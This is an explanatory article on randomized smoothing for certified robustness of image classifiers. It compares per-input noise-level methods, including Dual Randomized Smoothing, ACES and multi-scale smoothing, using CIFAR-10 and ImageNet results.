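In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev kept the base classifier fixed (the diffusion denoiser and vision transformer from Carlini and colleagues) and found the noise level $\sigma$ that gave each CIFAR-10 test image its largest certified radius. The best level varied widely between images. Their certified accuracies, computed from 10,000 noisy copies per image, show why. The classifier is right on 86.6% of images at $\sigma=0.25$ and 48.0% at $\sigma=1.0$, so at least 38.6% of images are classified correctly at the lower level but not at the higher one. Yet 7.3% of images have a certified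 radius of at least 1.75 at $\sigma=1.0$, which is more than sampling can certify at $\sigma=0.25$ or 0.5.

Part of this spread comes from the sampling ceiling rather than the images. With more noisy copies, some easy images would no longer need heavy noise.

### Optimizing the noise level for each input

In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues choose $\sigma$ for each input by gradient ascent. They start from some $\sigma_0$, draw noise vectors of standard deviation 1 and multiply them by the current $\sigma$. They average the network's softmax outputs on the noisy copies, compute a soft radius from the two largest averages, and adjust $\sigma$ to increase that radius. MACER does much the same, but changes the network's weights instead of $\sigma$.

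The method works on already trained networks. It raised the best baseline's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet. Also choosing $\sigma$ for each training image increased the gains to 9% and 6%.

The usual certificate does not cover this classifier. Suppose the optimizer picks $\sigma=0.5$ for a photograph of a cat, and the vote certifies a radius of 1.0. An attacker then moves the image a distance of 0.3, and the optimizer picks $\sigma=0.25$ for the altered image. The theorem guarantees that "cat" would still win the vote at $\sigma=0.5$, but the prediction now depends on the vote at $\sigma=0.25$, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

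Alfarra and colleagues repair this by storing every input with its prediction and certified region. When a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label, it takes the stored label, and its region shrinks to fit inside the stored one. If it lies outside but the two regions overlap, its region shrinks until they no longer do. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2021) similarly divide the input space into balls, each with its own constant $\sigma$, and store the balls during testing.

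This makes the certified regions consistent, but predictions depend on the order in which inputs arrive. If the altered cat arrives first and is labeled "dog", the system stores that label and may give it to the original photograph too. A real attacker would usually submit an altered image whose original the system has never received, so no stored region would protect it. Sun, Mao and Vechev add that storing regions prevents the system from processing inputs in parallel.

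The experiments did not test the repair either, because Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping regions with different labels, so the memory changed none of the radii. This is unsurprising, since test images usually lie much further apart than the sum of their radii.

### How little the noise level may change

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) asked how far $\sigma$ can vary between inputs without any memory of earlier inputs. Let $\sigma_0$ be the noise level at the original input and $\sigma_1$ the level at the perturbed one. The worst-case base classifier has a flat decision boundary when the two levels are equal, but a spherical one when they differ, which can make the certified radius much smaller in high dimensions.

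The reason is the length of the noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at $\sigma=0.5$ has an average L2 norm of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At $\sigma=0.475$, 5% lower, the average norm is 26.3, about four standard deviations away. A base classifier could return "cat" for noise of the first length and "dog" for noise of the second. If the original input used one noise level and the perturbed input the other, the classifier would label nearly every noisy copy of the original "cat" and nearly every noisy copy of the perturbed input "dog", even if the perturbation were almost zero. Since the certificate uses only $p_A$, it has to hold for such a classifier too.

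The table gives the smallest ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ that can certify anything at all.

| $p_A$ at the original input | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

These limits apply at distance zero and tighten as the distance grows. They rule out switching between noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5, a ratio of one half.

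Súkeník and colleagues then designed a noise level that changes slowly enough:

$$\sigma(x)=\sigma_b\exp\Big(r\big(\bar d(x)-m\big)\Big),$$

where $\bar d(x)$ is the average distance from $x$ to its 20 nearest training images, $m$ is a constant for normalization, and $\sigma_b$ is the base level. An image far from all others gets more noise, on the assumption that it is also far from the decision boundary. With $r=0.01$, moving the image a distance of 1 changes $\sigma$ by at most about 1%. Two images 16 apart, a typical distance on CIFAR-10, can differ by at most 17%.

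Because the noise level can vary so little between inputs, the method brings little benefit. It certified more images than constant noise for $\sigma_b$ of 0.12 and 0.25, mostly because certified accuracy dropped less abruptly at the largest radius that the number of samples can certify. It was generally worse at 0.5. Neither clean accuracy nor the unevenness in accuracy between classes differed significantly. On ImageNet, numerical problems prevented certification. Súkeník and colleagues concluded that noise levels that depend on the input have limited potential.

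### Choosing between a smoothed and an ordinary network

The restriction applies to a $\sigma$ that changes within the certified region. A method can avoid it by choosing among a few fixed options and certifying the choice. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) did this with ACES, a system that chooses between a smoothed classifier and a more accurate ordinary network that receives the clean image and comes with no guarantee.

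A selector decides between them, and the selector is itself a smoothed classifier. On each noisy copy it computes the entropy of the base classifier's softmax output and votes for the smoothed classifier if the entropy is below a threshold $\theta$. Certification then depends on the outcome of this vote:

- If the vote certifies the choice of the smoothed classifier, ACES returns that classifier's prediction. The radius is the smaller of the selector's and the classifier's.
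- If the vote certifies the choice of the ordinary network, ACES returns its prediction with a radius of zero.
- If the vote certifies neither choice, ACES returns a class only if both networks agree on it.

On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$, the smoothed classifier was a ResNet-50 trained with consistency regularization, and the ordinary network was an EfficientNet-B7. All figures are in percent.

| Threshold $\theta$ | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Images sent to the smoothed classifier | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
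|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 63.8 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 30.0 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 32.8 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 100 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 34.6 |

Reducing $\theta$ from 1.0 to 0.3 looks like a good trade, since it raises accuracy by 11.6 points and lowers certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 3 points. At $\theta=0.1$ the system classifies 80% of images correctly, but most of those predictions have no certificate at radius 0.5, so the 80% is not comparable with the clean accuracy of a fully smoothed classifier. Users can change $\theta$ after training without running the networks again.

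The selector needs no training, because the entropy comes from the smoothed classifier's own network. Horváth and colleagues also trained a separate selection network and found that it worked less well.

Jeong and Shin's multi-scale smoothing (2023) extended the choice to several noise levels. It tries the smoothed classifier at the largest $\sigma$ first and moves to a smaller $\sigma$ if that classifier abstains. Jeong and Shin report much larger certified radii than Súkeník and colleagues, and a better balance between accuracy and robustness. But the method always picks the largest $\sigma$ at which the classifier doesn't abstain, and Sun, Mao and Vechev point out that this $\sigma$ often doesn't give the largest radius. For example, if an image's top class gets 55% of the vote at $\sigma=1.0$ and 99% at $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radii are 0.13 and 1.16 respectively.

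### Two certificates and one radius

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (ICLR 2026) trains a network, called the estimator, to directly predict the best noise level for an image from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The estimator is the base of a smoothed classifier whose classes are noise levels. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using the chosen level.

Let $R_\sigma$ be the distance within which the estimator's choice provably stays the same, and $R_c$ the ordinary certified radius of the classifier at the chosen level. A perturbation shorter than both leaves the noise level unchanged. The classifier therefore uses the same $\sigma$ as for the original image, and its own certificate applies. The final radius is

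$$R_{\text{final}}=\min(R_\sigma,\,R_c).$$

Outside this distance, $\sigma$ may change as abruptly as it likes.

Sun, Mao and Vechev credit this freedom to a proof based on Lipschitz continuity (a limit on how fast the radius can change as the input moves), rather than the worst-case argument of Súkeník and colleagues. But the short argument above needs only the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. The limits on $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ don't matter because the ratio is exactly 1 throughout the certified region.

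Each of the two certificates can be wrong with a small probability, and the probability that at least one is wrong is no greater than the sum, even if the errors are not independent. Each certificate is therefore allowed an error probability of 0.0005, which keeps the total within the usual 0.001. This stricter limit barely reduces the radius. At $\sigma=1.0$ with 100,000 noisy copies, an image whose predicted class gets 99% of the votes has a radius of 2.29, and the stricter limit shrinks it by 0.002.

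One image goes through certification as follows, with 10,000 noisy copies at each stage.

1. The estimator always uses the same noise level, here $\sigma_e=1.0$. It votes for $\sigma=0.5$ on 9,300 of its copies.
2. The lower bound on this share is 0.921, so $R_\sigma = 1.0\times\Phi^{-1}(0.921)=1.41$.
3. The classifier receives new copies with noise of 0.5 and labels 9,900 of them "cat".
4. The lower bound is 0.986, so $R_c=0.5\times\Phi^{-1}(0.986)=1.10$.
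5. The system returns "cat" with a radius of 1.10.

If the estimator had voted for 0.5 on only 7,000 copies, $R_\sigma$ and the final radius would both be 0.48, no matter how consistent the classifier's votes were. The estimator must therefore be robust as well as accurate. For the same reason, $\sigma_e$ is at least as large as every level on the list. With $\sigma_e=0.25$, no image could get a radius above about 0.8. The estimator therefore has to choose a level for every image under the heaviest noise in use, including images that need light noise because heavy noise hides their content.

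### Training the estimator and the classifier

To train the estimator, Sun, Mao and Vechev need images labelled with their best noise levels. They find these levels by certifying every training image at each level on the list with a fixed classifier. This would take far too long with the usual number of noisy copies, so they use only 100. The resulting radii are too small, but choosing the best level only requires comparing them. Using 1,000 or 10,000 copies made little difference on CIFAR-10.

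Picking one correct answer would exaggerate small differences. If an image has radii of 0.35, 0.40 and 0 at the three levels, choosing 0.25 instead of 0.5 costs only 0.05. The training target is therefore a soft label,

$$y_i=\frac{\exp(R_i)}{\sum_j\exp(R_j)},$$

where $R_i$ is the radius at level $i$. For this image the label is 36%, 38% and 26%. The targets are never very decisive, because 100 copies cannot certify more than about $1.5\sigma$ at the usual error limit. An image that wins every vote at all three levels has radii of about 0.38, 0.75 and 1.5, and its label still gives only 56% to the best of them.

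With soft labels, the estimator found the best noise level less often, but it made fewer mistakes that greatly reduced the certified radius. Certified accuracy improved at almost every radius.

With a target of 38% against 36%, noise can easily flip the estimator's choice, which would make $R_\sigma$ small. The loss therefore includes the consistency penalty of Jeong and Shin, with a weight of $\lambda=40$ on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. The penalty is stronger for images with larger certified radii, since they lose most from a small $R_\sigma$. The penalty made the estimator less accurate, but $R_\sigma$ limited far fewer images. Certified accuracy fell slightly at small radii and rose at large ones. The loss also gives more weight to images whose best noise level is rare, because otherwise the estimator could do well by nearly always choosing the common level.

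The classifier is then fine-tuned to suit the estimator. The estimator selects a noise level for each training image, and the classifier trains on a copy that has been noised at that level and then denoised, paired with the true label. Fine-tuning changes which noise level is best for some images, so the estimator can be retrained on new radii, and the two steps can be repeated. One round of fine-tuning the classifier improved certified accuracy at all radii. Retraining the estimator afterwards improved it further, mainly at medium radii. More rounds would probably add little for the extra training they require.

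On CIFAR-10, the procedure took about 19.5 hours on one NVIDIA RTX 4090 card, with two rounds for the estimator and one for the classifier. On ImageNet, finding the best noise levels alone took 42 hours on 128 cards, or about 5,400 GPU-hours, and there was no second round for the estimator. Training the estimator on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, or replacing its ResNet-110 with a ResNet-20, reduced the compute needed and had little effect on the results.

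### Gains over earlier per-input methods

The CIFAR-10 results below are certified accuracies in percent, from 10,000 noisy copies. All rows use a diffusion denoiser and a vision transformer.

| Method | $r=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma=0.25$ | 86.6 | 73.9 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed $\sigma=0.5$ | 73.5 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 0 |
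| Fixed $\sigma=1.0$ | 48.0 | 39.9 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Multi-scale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 54.8 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Dual | 68.3 | 55.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 57.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 17.8 | 12.5 | 6.7 |

At radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, the fine-tuned dual system improves on multi-scale smoothing by 6.1, 5.7 and 3.4 points, which are relative gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7%. It is also ahead at every other nonzero radius, but its clean accuracy is 6 points lower.

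*Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports 60% more computation than with a fixed noise level, with certification taking 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. Multi-scale smoothing took 20.2 seconds on average, but up to 42 for images that went through all three levels.

On ImageNet the list of noise levels was 0.5 and 1.0.

| Method | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma=0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
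| Fixed $\sigma=1.0$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multi-scale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Here the dual system's relative gains over multi-scale smoothing are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. If the test used the usual 500 images, as the rounding of the figures suggests, the 2.8-point lead at radius 1.5 could be due to chance. But at radius 2.0, the dual system certifies a third fewer images.

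### Where a fixed noise level still wins

In the CIFAR-10 table, a fixed $\sigma=0.5$ beats the fine-tuned dual system at every listed radius up to 1.25, although its classifier had no fine-tuning. In the ImageNet table, it does so at every listed radius up to 1.5. The dual system can certify larger radii than $\sigma=0.5$ can, but on CIFAR-10 it does so for fewer than one image in ten. It is also much more accurate than $\sigma=1.0$ at small radii. The compromise may be worthwhile for someone who needs both large certified radii and good accuracy at small radii from one classifier. For a target radius of 1.0, $\sigma=0.5$ would be more accurate and faster to certify.

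Almost all of the shortfall comes from the estimator. If the estimator always chose the best noise level and $R_\sigma$ were never the smaller radius, the dual system would do at least as well at each radius as the best fixed level for that radius. Before fine-tuning, it would then reach at least 86.6% clean accuracy and at least 28.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, but it actually reaches 68.3% and 19.9%.

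CIFAR-10 experiments with other lists of levels also point to the estimator. These experiments used no fine-tuning and set $\sigma_e$ to the largest level on each list.

| Noise levels | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5 | 63.5 | 48.4 | 25.9 | 11.6 | 0 |
| 0.25, 1.0 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.5, 1.0 | 52.0 | 38.4 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 55.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
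| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 50.2 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

Adding 0.75 to the standard list of noise levels lowers certified accuracy at every radius, although a perfect estimator could only gain from an extra option. Sun, Mao and Vechev suspect that more options make the choice harder to predict and certify. Removing 1.0 helps at every radius up to 1.5, probably in part because the estimator then has to handle only half as much noise. With only 0.25 and 0.5, the dual system has 78.4% clean accuracy, which is 5 points higher than with a fixed $\sigma=0.5$, but its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is about 3 points lower. This is the paper's clearest example of varying the noise level to improve accuracy at small radii without losing much at medium ones.

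### How much rests on the denoiser

The proof doesn't require a denoiser, but both parts of the system use one in the main experiments, and the paper doesn't test the system without one. The denoiser lets one classifier work at several noise levels, whereas a network trained on noisy images usually works well only at the level it was trained on. The denoiser probably also handles much of the estimator's task, which would explain why a ResNet-20 is enough for the rest.

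The weak results at large radii come partly from this choice of classifier. A single ResNet-110 that Jeong and Shin trained with consistency regularization at $\sigma=0.5$ certifies 36.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0 and 22.8% at 1.5, compared with 24.7% and 12.5% for the fine-tuned dual system. Certification of the ResNet-110 used ten times as many noisy copies, but that explains little of the gap at these radii.

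The estimator can also route each image to a different network depending on the noise level. Sun, Mao and Vechev tried this on CIFAR-10 with two specialists, a denoising system fine-tuned for $\sigma=0.25$ and the noise-trained network from the paper on average certified radius for $\sigma=1.0$. This combination did better than routing with the same denoising system, without fine-tuning, at both noise levels. Routing only among noise-trained networks would remove the denoiser from the classifier, but an estimator that still used a denoiser would take up most of the computation. In the timings above, the estimator added about 8.5 seconds per image. That is 60% of the time taken by a denoiser and a vision transformer, but it would be a much larger percentage of the time taken by a noise-trained network, which certifies far faster.
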